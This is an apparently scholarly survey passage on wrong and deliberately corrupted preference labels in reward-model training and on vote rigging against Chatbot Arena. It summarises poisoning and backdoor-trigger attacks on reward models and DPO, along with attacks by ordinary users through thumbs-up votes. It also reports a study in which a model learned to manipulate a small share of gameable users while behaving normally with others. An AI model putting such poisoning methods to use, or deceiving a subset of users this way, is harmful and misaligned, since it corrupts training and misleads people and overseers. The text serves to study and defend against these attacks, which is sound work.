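Several widely used datasets have no repeated items, so researchers have used models to look for wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding mislabelled data.

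| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Items | Items flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab flags an item if a classifier predicts a different label with enough confidence. The estimated noise is the share of items flagged. Pan and colleagues conclude that noise is widespread and in some datasets amounts to "severe corruption nearing 50%". Taken literally, the table would mean that HH-RLHF has about eleven times as much noise as HelpSteer.

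The two datasets contain different kinds of ratings, however. HelpSteer's raters scored the helpfulness of single responses from 0 to 4, and Pan and colleagues labeled scores above the median positive and the rest negative. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses a rater chose, and Pan and colleagues do not explain in their appendix how they converted these choices into labels for single responses. If they labeled every chosen response good and every rejected one bad, they created many misleading labels themselves. When both responses in a pair are fine, as with the two questions about a running routine, one would still be labeled bad, and a classifier given only that response has no information about the slightly better one.

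The estimate also depends on how well the classifier can do the task. A classifier that guesses will disagree with about half of all labels when the two classes are equally common. SHP's 47.77% is close to that, so it may mainly reflect a classifier that couldn't predict those labels. Even a classifier that always identified the majority preference would disagree with many honest raters. If attentive people split 70 to 30 on a pair, it would disagree with 30% of them.

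A low estimate can be misleading too, because a classifier that learns from the ratings can also learn the raters' mistakes. If raters consistently prefer confident falsehoods, the classifier will predict that preference and not flag the labels. Coordinated raters who mislabel one topic in the same way could also go undetected. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's scores, so the low estimate for that dataset may mean only that one model's scores are easy for another to predict.

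The same caution applies to the finding that more than 25% of a dataset conflicts with a committee of reward models. Both figures are rates of disagreement with models. To estimate how many labels are wrong, qualified people would have to re-rate a sample of flagged and unflagged items without knowing which were which. Pan and colleagues themselves treat the original test labels of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as correct when they evaluate their method.

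### Quality control in a volunteer dataset

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, published an unusual amount about how it dealt with bad contributions. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) describe a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote the prompts and nearly all the replies, and rated one another's messages.

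Under the paper's settings, three volunteers reviewed each new prompt or reply, which needed an acceptance score of at least 0.6. If that score is the share of favourable reviews, two out of three were enough. Reviewers could mark messages as spam, and the system removed those that several people had marked. It also deleted any reply that received more than four red flags. Volunteers earned points when others rated their messages highly and could lose points for spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, and moderators could delete everything a user had written.

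The project also tried to keep out text from other chatbots. LAION, the organisation behind it, told volunteers to penalise such text in *Classifying an assistant reply*, its instructions for reviewing replies. It suggested detectors such as ZeroGPT but warned that they can mistake human writing for a chatbot's. Moderators banned people who posted ChatGPT's answers, and the organisers searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some of this text probably remained. LAION's instructions also told volunteers to skip a reply if they couldn't determine whether it was accurate, which gave unqualified raters an alternative to guessing.

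In a sample of 74,781 messages in five languages, the project had deleted 3,422, or about 4.6%. This figure isn't an estimate of contamination, because moderators also removed messages for poor grammar or factual errors, and deleting a message also deleted all the replies below it. An automated toxicity detector gave the deleted messages an average score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for the remaining messages. The moderators evidently removed worse material, although most of it wasn't toxic. The project also released the messages it had filtered out as spam, so outsiders can check what the filter caught.

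These rules mainly protect the text of the conversations. Volunteers also ranked competing replies, and the project combined three rankings of each set of replies into one for training reward models. But a volunteer who ranks replies at random produces no message that others can report.

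## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a released dataset are wrong, so audits can't measure the harm that wrong labels do. Experimenters instead take labels they treat as correct, reverse a known share of them, and train models on the result.

### Why random and targeted errors differ

Suppose that responses of one kind truly win a share p of their comparisons, and that every label has the same probability e of coming out reversed. Such a response wins in the data if it truly won and the label is right, or if it truly lost and the label is wrong:

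observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, a true win rate of 0.80 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.386 to 0.754. Random flips multiply the better response's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, so the lead becomes a deficit only if more than half of the labels are flipped. A rater who clicks at random is right half the time, so a flip rate of 20% is equivalent to random clickers supplying 40% of the labels.

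Developers can recover some of the lost signal by buying more labels. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, they need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many to be as sure of the order of two closely matched responses as they would be with no flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. But more labels don't restore the size of the difference between responses. At a flip rate of 20%, a response that would always win without flips has a recorded win rate of only 0.80, so the data can't support a score difference above 1.386 between two responses that raters compared directly.

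Targeted corruption can reverse a learned preference with a small share of the labels. For example, a feature such as a recommendation for a particular brand might appear in one of the two responses in 10% of pairs, and honest raters might choose the response with the feature 30% of the time. If coordinated raters supply half of the labels on these pairs, or 5% of all labels, and always choose the response with the feature, its win rate becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. The score difference goes from −0.847 to +0.619, so the reward model learns to favour a feature that honest raters usually reject. Randomly flipping 5% of all labels would have raised the win rate only to 0.32.

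The win rate passes 50% once the group's share of the labels on those pairs exceeds (0.5 − p)/(1 − p). For p = 0.30, that is 28.6% of those labels, or 2.9% of the whole dataset. If the feature appeared in only 1% of pairs, 0.29% of the dataset would be enough. The percentage of bad labels that a dataset can tolerate therefore depends on how rare the feature is and how strongly honest raters feel about it.

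### What random noise does to trained models

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of random preference noise on T5-Large, a small model with 770 million parameters. They trained it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry penalty to the language model instead of using a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

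Gao and colleagues trained a larger reward model, with 11 billion parameters, on human preferences and treated its judgments as correct. They had T5-Large write pairs of Reddit summaries or chatbot replies, labelled the pairs with the larger model, and added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. In one version, every label had the same chance of being flipped. In another, flips were more likely when the two responses had similar scores. In a third, they added random errors to the scores before comparing them. After training T5-Large, they counted how often the larger model preferred the trained version's responses to the original's.

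At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise were about equally harmful. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, but made it slightly worse at 50%.

This pattern roughly fits the flip formula. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% reduces the factor 1 − 2e from 0.8 to 0.6, which leaves most of the signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the factor from 0.2 to zero. But none of the three kinds of noise depended on the topic of the response, so their similar effects are not evidence about raters who concentrate on one topic. The judge was also trained on human labels, so it would have shared any systematic errors in them.

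More recent work used larger models. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on clean and noisy preferences by using each to train a language model with reinforcement learning. They measured progress with a separate "gold" score that stood in for true quality. The gold score kept rising with the clean reward model, but the noisy one degraded training. Even a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can fail this way, because reinforcement learning trains the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates.

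Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models with about 3 billion parameters on three datasets after randomly flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. The damage varied widely by dataset. When they trained on Skywork-Reward, a collection of preference pairs, accuracy on an outside test called RewardBench fell from 83.9% with no labels flipped to 69.4% with 20% flipped and 60.6% with 40% flipped. For HH-RLHF, the corresponding figures were 66.5%, 65.8% and 64.4%.

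One possible reason for HH-RLHF's small decline is that its labels were already poor. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% raises the error rate to 35%, not 45%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. The 0% condition therefore already contains errors, and the reward model has less accuracy to lose.

At low rates, random flips can be hard to notice. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. With 5% of labels randomly flipped, the smaller model scored 92.8 on a safety test, compared with 92.3 without the flips, and the larger model's score fell by less than a point. Both models' scores on ordinary conversation fell by about five points.

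### Where the figures of 0.5% and 0.3% come from

The most alarming findings on poisoned preference data are that corrupting 0.5% or even 0.3% of it is enough to change a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite both figures in a short review of earlier work, but the results depend heavily on conditions stated in the original papers.

The 0.5% figure comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues' *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024). They used 42,537 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, so 0.5% was roughly 212 pairs. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO, using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. For each corrupted pair, they reversed the label and added a trigger phrase to the end of the prompt. They wanted the model to misbehave only when the trigger appeared, the kind of sabotage Casper and colleagues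 had described.

They then had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 when the researchers had selected the 0.5% of pairs that mattered most to training, and 2.26 when they had picked 0.5% at random. Random selection needed 4% of the data to reach a similar score, 3.43. At 0.1%, selected pairs raised the score no more than random ones. The effect at 0.5% was still small after two passes, when the model scored 2.09 with selected pairs and 1.99 with random ones.

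Most raters couldn't do two things that this attack involved. Pathmanathan and colleagues selected the pairs using a model they had already trained on the complete clean dataset, and they added a trigger to the prompt, which a rater who only compares responses usually can't do. When they reversed labels without a trigger, they needed to flip 25% of the data, selected for influence, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. That is 50 times the 0.5% reported for the attack with a trigger. The attack without a trigger is closer to what a hostile contractor could do, although a chatbot user who both writes the prompt and rates the answer could add a trigger.

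*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests an attacker who flips labels without changing the prompts or responses, so the attack uses no trigger. The attacker targets a reward model based on LLaMA-7B and trained on safety data with the standard Bradley-Terry method. The attacker tries to raise or lower the scores of particular responses, and succeeds if the reward model ranks them where the attacker wants. Flipping 0.3% of the labels achieved this nearly 100% of the time.

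Wu and colleagues call this their most extreme case. In many of their other tests, which included simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, the attacks needed 1–10% of the data for similar success. The attacker could also choose to reverse the labels most relevant to the target responses. As in the brand example, a small share of the dataset can contain much of the evidence about one thing. The figure of nearly 100% refers to the reward model's rankings, though Wu and colleagues report that the attack also had a significant effect on language models trained with the poisoned reward model.

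### Newer results on targeted corruption

Shi and colleagues ran a more recent test without a trigger. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down a reward model's internal activity into components that people can interpret, and found 32 related to safety. They reversed the labels of the pairs that most strongly activated the safe components. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, reduced the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 86.9. Flipping 5% reduced them to 71.8 and 75.1.

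The models' conversation scores hardly changed, and at 5% they were slightly higher than before, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage. These results support the claim that a fraction of a percent can matter for reward models. However, a fall of eight or nine points is far from complete control, and Shi and colleagues did not train a language model with the damaged reward models.

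The researchers also tried a less informed attack, flipping labels according to scores that GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, gave the pairs. This barely affected safety. With 5% of labels flipped, the smaller model trained on them still scored 91.9 on safety, although its conversation score dropped from 89.4 to 76.8. The successful attack depended on access to the internals of a reward model already trained on the same data. A rater who reverses the labels that seem important is in a position more like GPT-4o-mini's, and so may do less damage to the intended target and more to other abilities.

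Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, explain mathematically why some datasets are easier to poison than others. They study a simplified form of DPO in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. In this setting, each flipped label has a fixed effect, whatever the model has learned so far, so an attacker can calculate it in advance. For example, if the model gives the labelled winner an 80% chance, the pair pulls that response's score up with a strength of 0.2. Flipping the label makes the pair pull the score down with a strength of 0.8, a total change of 1. The change is also 1 if the model gives the winner a 30% chance (from 0.7 up to 0.3 down).

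The attacker must find a small set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. This is easy if the dataset has many pairs that differ in the relevant way, but if it has few, there may be no combination of flips that reaches the target. Yang and colleagues prove that in some cases every attack with a limited number of flips must fail. Their proofs cover only the simplified model, but a developer could in principle use such a result to certify that a dataset resists these attacks, which no experiment with a particular attack can do.

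In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues ran two types of attack in eight scenarios on 22 widely used models. They found that larger models were not always more resistant. They also found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and its effect, according to the summary in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, an increase from 0.1% to 1% raises the effect as much as an increase from 1% to 10%, so reducing contamination from 10% to 1% would leave much of the harm in place.

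Some attacks in the same literature don't involve raters. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds entire preference pairs, including the responses, to make the model speak well or badly of a chosen subject. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a dishonest training service that finds the pairs on one topic and reverses their labels. These results apply to a compromised supplier or an insider, either of whom has much more control than a contractor who only rates responses.

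### Manipulation through ordinary users' votes

Chatbot companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who, unlike contractors, choose their own prompts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, examined what a user could do with prompts and votes alone. The user prompts the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it produces the false one. If the company later trains on these votes, it reinforces the falsehood, and the change can carry over to other users' conversations.

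Hillel and colleagues tested the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta and checked the results on another 7-billion-parameter model. They mainly trained with KTO, which learns from votes on single responses, but the attack also worked with DPO. They report that hundreds of interactions were enough to plant false facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news. GPT-5 also produced both options when given the prompts, but they did not train it on the votes.

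The highest success rates in the paper come from an easier version of the attack, in which the attacker wrote the poisoned examples directly into the training data. An ordinary user can't do this. When 10% of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

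One person can easily cast two hundred votes, but they would be only 0.01% of a dataset of two million. Whether they would still work at that scale is important for real chatbots. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. A result from 2,000 examples can't establish that this holds for user votes, but if it does, adding honest votes on other subjects gives little protection.

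The attack is also more dangerous when few other people ask about the subject. One of the planted falsehoods concerned an invented animal called a "wag". Honest users have no reason to ask about wags, so the attacker supplies all of the feedback on them, however large the rest of the dataset is. False claims about a famous company would also get votes from people who know they are false.

A small group of users can have a similar effect without intending any harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from a population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that the model could win their approval through bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation, and it behaved badly with them but normally with nearly everyone else. The other 98% rarely saw the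 bad behaviour, so their ratings did not correct it, and averages over all users would not have revealed it.

### Whether real raters could do the same

One person can easily supply 0.5% of a small dataset. If OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5%. In a project with 10,000 contractors who do equal work, supplying 0.5% of the data would take 50 accounts, not far above the 40 that one operator claimed to AlgorithmWatch.

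But the experimenters could choose which labels to corrupt, while a rater can usually corrupt only the labels on items the platform assigns. Suppose a hostile contractor had supplied 2.5% of the labels in the dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, and the platform had assigned the pairs at random. The contractor would have labelled over 1,000 pairs, but only about five of the 212 that the experimenters selected for corruption.

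Random assignment also protects against a group that favours a feature wherever it appears, without knowing which pairs matter most. Such a group has about the same share of the labels on every topic. To reverse a preference that honest raters hold by 70% to 30%, it would need to supply 28.6% of all labels, compared with 2.9% if it could concentrate on the relevant pairs. Forty accounts out of 10,000 would raise the win rate only from 0.300 to about 0.303.

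Random assignment gives weaker protection when honest raters are almost evenly split. If they choose a feature 48% of the time, a group that supplies 3.9% of the labels can give it a majority. The protection also fails when raters can influence which items they get. If a platform lets people skip items without limit, a group that does 5% of the rating could skip everything else and supply half of the labels on a topic that makes up 10% of the pairs. Specialist projects also concentrate raters, because only a few accounts qualify to see the items.

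An attacker also needs to know which preference pairs most influence the particular model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that, of the most influential 0.5% of pairs for each of their three models, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Someone who chose which labels to corrupt by studying one public model might miss most of the pairs that matter for another. Contractors usually have no access to the company's model or to other raters' labels, although an employee of the labelling firm might have access to the labels.

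The laboratory results are therefore best read as evidence of what well-informed attackers can do to small models. They don't show that a careless contractor who supplies 0.5% of the labels implants any behavior in the model. The more realistic danger comes from groups that can choose their topics, such as chatbot users and specialists.

### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Developers can also change training so that wrong labels do less harm. A common method, label smoothing, assumes each label has a fixed probability e of being wrong. The penalty for a pair becomes 1 − e times the penalty for the recorded label plus e times the penalty for the opposite one. This discourages extreme confidence, but it doesn't undo the errors. If flipped labels have reduced a win rate from 0.80 to 0.68, smoothing with e = 0.2 lowers the model's prediction further, to about 0.61.

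Another method does reverse the flips on average, by subtracting the penalty for the opposite label:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over many pairs, the formula gives the penalty that clean data would have produced. It requires the flip rate e to be known and the same for every pair, and it becomes unstable as e approaches 50%. At e = 0.4, the formula takes three times the first penalty and subtracts twice the second, so chance variation in the labels affects training much more.

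Zhang and colleagues tested reward models based on both methods, called cDPO and rDPO. They also tested ROPO, which gives less weight to pairs that look mislabelled, and their own method, collaborative reward modeling. The table gives average accuracy across their tests.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 72.4% | 67.8% | 63.4% |
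| cDPO (label smoothing) | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| rDPO (correction for a known flip rate) | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO (less weight for suspect pairs) | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| Collaborative reward modeling | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the three existing methods recovered about 2 of the 4.6 points that the ordinary model lost. With 40% flipped, they did worse than the ordinary model. The paper's averages for the ordinary model differ from its individual results by up to 0.6 points, but this doesn't change the ranking.

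Collaborative reward modeling trains two reward models at once. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels agree most strongly with its own scores, and the other model trains on them. The remaining pairs go unused. Training also moves from easy pairs to harder ones. This method had the best averages in every condition, but much of its advantage was already present without added noise. With 40% of labels flipped, it lost 8.7 points relative to its result on unflipped data, almost as many as the ordinary model's 9.0. The method may be removing errors that were already in the datasets, or it may just be a better way to train. It also needs an estimate of the error rate to decide how many pairs to drop.

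It assumes that wrong labels are hard to learn because they contradict the rest of the data. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar idea, averaging the outputs of ten reward models to decide how far to trust each label in HH-RLHF. For the pair in which a rater preferred "That's a tough one" to the study advice, the method trains almost entirely on the opposite label.

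There is some evidence that checking labels against reward models' scores catches real mistakes. GPT-4's choices matched only 16% of the original labels in the group that the scores most strongly contradicted, and 96% in the group that they most strongly supported. A reward model trained on only the most contradicted fifth of the data did worse than chance on held-out pairs. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had selected pairs that contradict what a model learns from the rest of the data. Labels from honest people with unusual tastes would end up in the same group.

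Gao and colleagues tried a simpler filter that dropped close pairs, keeping only those for which the Bradley-Terry formula gave one response at least, say, an 80% chance of winning. This improved the trained model when errors were more common on close pairs, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help when every pair was equally likely to be flipped, because the remaining pairs had the same share of errors. The filter relied on scores from the model that defined the correct answers, and no developer has those scores in practice. Holding T5-Large closer to its starting point during training generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

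None of these assumptions fits coordinated raters who concentrate on one topic. In the brand example, the group supplied 5% of the labels, but honest raters would have favoured the brand in 30% of those cases anyway, so only 3.5% of all labels are wrong. Correcting for a uniform flip rate of 3.5% would change the brand's win rate from 0.65 to 0.66, further from the true value of 0.30. Methods that drop labels the model rates as unlikely do no better, because 65% of the labels on pairs involving the brand favour it, which makes the honest labels against it look like mistakes.

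Wu and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice. They applied several defences designed for other kinds of data poisoning, but their attack on the safety data remained nearly 100% effective. Shi and colleagues had modest success with a filter aimed at a specific topic. They removed the 4% of pairs whose labels fitted worst with their safety components, which raised the safety score of the smaller model from 92.3 to 94.2 and that of the larger one from 94.9 to 96.5. However, they tested the filter on errors already in the datasets, not on a deliberate attack, and the developer must know which topic needs protection. A safety filter would not target labels that promote a brand.

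## Vote manipulation on public chatbot leaderboards

The operators of public leaderboards know even less about their raters than labelling firms do. Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 without requiring a login, which left it exposed to sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many voters.

Arena calls each comparison a battle and ranks the models by the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit all the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain that Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win for each side. Under Arena's rules as of late 2026, given in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model joins the leaderboard once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

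The models are anonymous during the vote, which makes it harder for a fan or a developer to favour one of them. But models' responses have recognisable patterns, and several research teams have shown that a voter can usually identify which model wrote a response.

A high rank is worth money because companies use it to market their models, as The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* notes, and people bet on it. The Polymarket betting market *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* paid out according to Arena's ranking on that day in 2025 and attracted about $135,000 in trades. Someone with no connection to an AI company can therefore profit from moving a model up by one place.

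Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) point out in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that the makers of popular automated benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, cite a high correlation with Arena as evidence that their methods work. A rigged Arena ranking could therefore make a poor automated grader look accurate.

### Why close scores are fragile

Scores contain chance error even when every voter is honest. If a model has n votes, mostly from fairly even battles, its score has a standard error of about 2/√n in Bradley-Terry units. That is 11 points on Arena's scale after 1,000 votes and 2.5 after 20,000. Two models whose true scores differ by 10 points could easily appear in the wrong order at 1,000 votes each.

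By the same approximation, an attacker who adds k votes for a model with n votes raises its score by about 2k/n, so closing a gap of g takes about gn/2 votes. A gap of 10 points is 0.0576 in Bradley-Terry units, and closing it takes about 29 votes if the model has 1,000 votes and about 576 if it has 20,000. Adding only √n votes, or about 141 for a model with 20,000, shifts the score by about one standard error, so an attack of that size is hard to distinguish from random variation.

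Surprising votes have a stronger pull on the scores, just as surprising labels do in a reward model. The pull is 0.5 when a model loses an even battle and 0.95 when it loses to an opponent with a 5% chance of winning.

Huang, Shen and colleagues measured how few votes determine which model ranks first. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the first- and second-place models, both preview versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which version was originally ahead, but in both votes the same version had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

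They ran the same check on other leaderboards and on sports results:

| Ranking | Source of the results | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model as judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
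| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A language model as judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two carefully chosen votes can change the leader, but removing two at random almost never would, and an outsider can't delete votes anyway. The result mainly shows how close the race was. Removing a tiny share of games also changes the leader in basketball rankings, which don't depend on careless voters. Replacing the visitors with a language model doesn't solve the problem either, since Huang, Shen and colleagues found that neither kind of judge produced consistently more fragile rankings.

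One suggested reason MT-bench is more robust is that it uses expert raters and 80 carefully written questions. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, so its top two may be further apart in score. Arena also publishes ranks that account for margins of error. On some leaderboards, removing a small share of the votes changed even these ranks, so that a model no longer held first place alone.

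Zhao and colleagues tested how careless voters affect the rankings. They treated about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models as correct, replaced some with random choices, and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% of votes random, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. With 5% random, Llama-2-13b-chat instead fell two places. Random votes don't favour any model, so these changes reflect chance among closely matched models.

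Votes that always favoured one model had a more consistent effect. At 10%, the same three models rose to 28th, 29th and 17th. The 10% seems to be a share of each model's own battles, because the three together appear in less than a tenth of the dataset. If so, each attack used at most about 550 votes.

### Replays with rigged votes

In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues published larger simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They added simulated malicious votes to a log of 1,670,250 Arena votes from 477,322 users and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles. Their simulated attacker recognises the target model with 95% accuracy and votes only when that model seems to be present.

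| Target's starting rank | Votes it already had | Goal | Rigged votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 20,071 | Rise to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | Rise to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd | 77,509 | Fall to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th | 2,443 | Rise to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper's text, moving a high-ranked model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but moving one model from third to fourth took more than three times as many. That model already had far more votes than the others, which made its score harder to shift.

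An attacker spends most of their effort waiting for the target model to appear. If the site picks two of 129 models at random, any one model appears in about 1.6% of battles. New models can appear much more often because the site needs votes on them quickly. When Zhao and colleagues entered 100 battles in October 2024, two models that were released two days later supplied 20% of the responses, so at least one of them appeared in at least 20 battles. An attacker who knows a model's launch date could therefore work much faster. The model's developer is likely to know the date, and can also recognise its own model more easily than an outsider can.

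Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to promote a target model without waiting for it to appear in a battle. The site had more than 190 models by then, so only about 1% of battles would involve a given target. But Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote in any battle can affect every model's score. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote against the rival in a battle with some third model lowers the rival's score, and the target may overtake it without taking part. A vote for a model that the target has often beaten also helps, because the target's earlier wins are then over a higher-rated model.

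Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million logged votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who voted only in battles that included the target model raised it by about four places on average, while one who voted in every battle raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared in a battle, votes on other models raised it by five or six places. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced these gains by at most about one place.

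Their abstract says that "hundreds" of new votes are enough, but their main experiments add 20,000, or about 2,000 for each place gained. They also count every battle as a vote, including those in which the attacker abstains, whereas Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only the votes cast when the attacker thinks the target is present. Their vote counts should therefore be compared with the tens of thousands of battles that the simpler attack needed. Several of the tests also start with a target in 92nd place, and a ten-place rise from there does not show what it would take to reach first.

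In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 logged votes, the attacker had to identify the models it was seeing. One version of the attack raised the target model about five places on average, and another, which used only the public scores, raised it about three. Voting only in the target's battles raised it about two, even when the attacker identified models perfectly.

Both teams worked on copies of the vote log, not the live leaderboard. Every rigged vote counted in these runs, so the figures apply to a leaderboard without defenses.

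### What defences cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + preparation

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing. The remaining cost is the preparation needed to recognise the target model, which the researchers estimate at no more than $440. They give no total cost for a site with defences.

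Requiring a login raises the price of each account an attacker uses, and a rate limit raises the number of accounts needed. Most honest visitors already have the email address or phone number needed to log in, but an attacker needs many. If an account costs $1 and can enter 50 battles, the 45,000 battles that took a model from second to first would require 900 accounts and cost about $1,340 in total. That is three times as much as before but still small compared with $135,000 in bets. A limit of five battles would raise the cost to $9,440 but would also turn away honest users who vote often. Users in the log cast only about 3.5 votes on average, so a low limit would affect a minority, though perhaps a valuable one.

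Attackers can pay services to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated programs, so CAPTCHAs add a small cost to each action. The checks in place in 2024 did not stop Zhao and colleagues from using a program to vote in 100 battles on the live site. They voted only for ties to avoid favouring any model. The site accepted the votes but may have discarded them in later screening.

If a leaderboard refused repeated prompts, attackers would have to prepare for a new prompt each time. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that each action would then cost about $2.20. At that price, 45,000 battles would cost $99,000. But Min and colleagues were able to recognise models from responses to prompts they had not prepared for, so the real cost may be much lower.

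**Statistical tests on a user's votes.** Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate how unusual an account's votes would be for an honest user, and flag the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users have votes at least as unusual. The test would also flag about 1% of honest accounts, or roughly 4,800 of those in the log if the site tested them all. It catches attackers who vote at random in battles that don't include the model they are targeting, but misses those who follow the public ranking in these battles, because their votes look ordinary. The site could make these attackers easier to detect by publishing slightly altered scores, so that votes based on them look unusual. Larger alterations would catch more attackers but make the public ranking less accurate.

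**Discarding improbable votes.** Min and colleagues tried a filter that discards votes for a model that was unlikely to win, based on existing scores. Even when it removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance, the attacks that used all battles still raised their target model six or seven places. The filter also distorts honest results. If one model beats another 80% of the time, the filter deletes the other 20% of votes, and the stronger model appears to win every time. A new model that really performed better than its early score would struggle to raise that score.

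A rich attacker could also hire many real people to log in and cast only a few votes each. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that no defence they considered would stop this, and aim only to make an attack more expensive.

### Reported incidents and Arena's current rules

Both teams warned the platform in 2024, and members of its staff then worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues on the paper. It includes a statement from Chatbot Arena that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". The site already had bot protection, rate limits and screening for malicious users, and was adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA. The statement is useful evidence that crude, large-scale attacks had not occurred, since these measures should detect them. It is weaker evidence about attackers who imitate ordinary voters, because the paper's tests often missed them.

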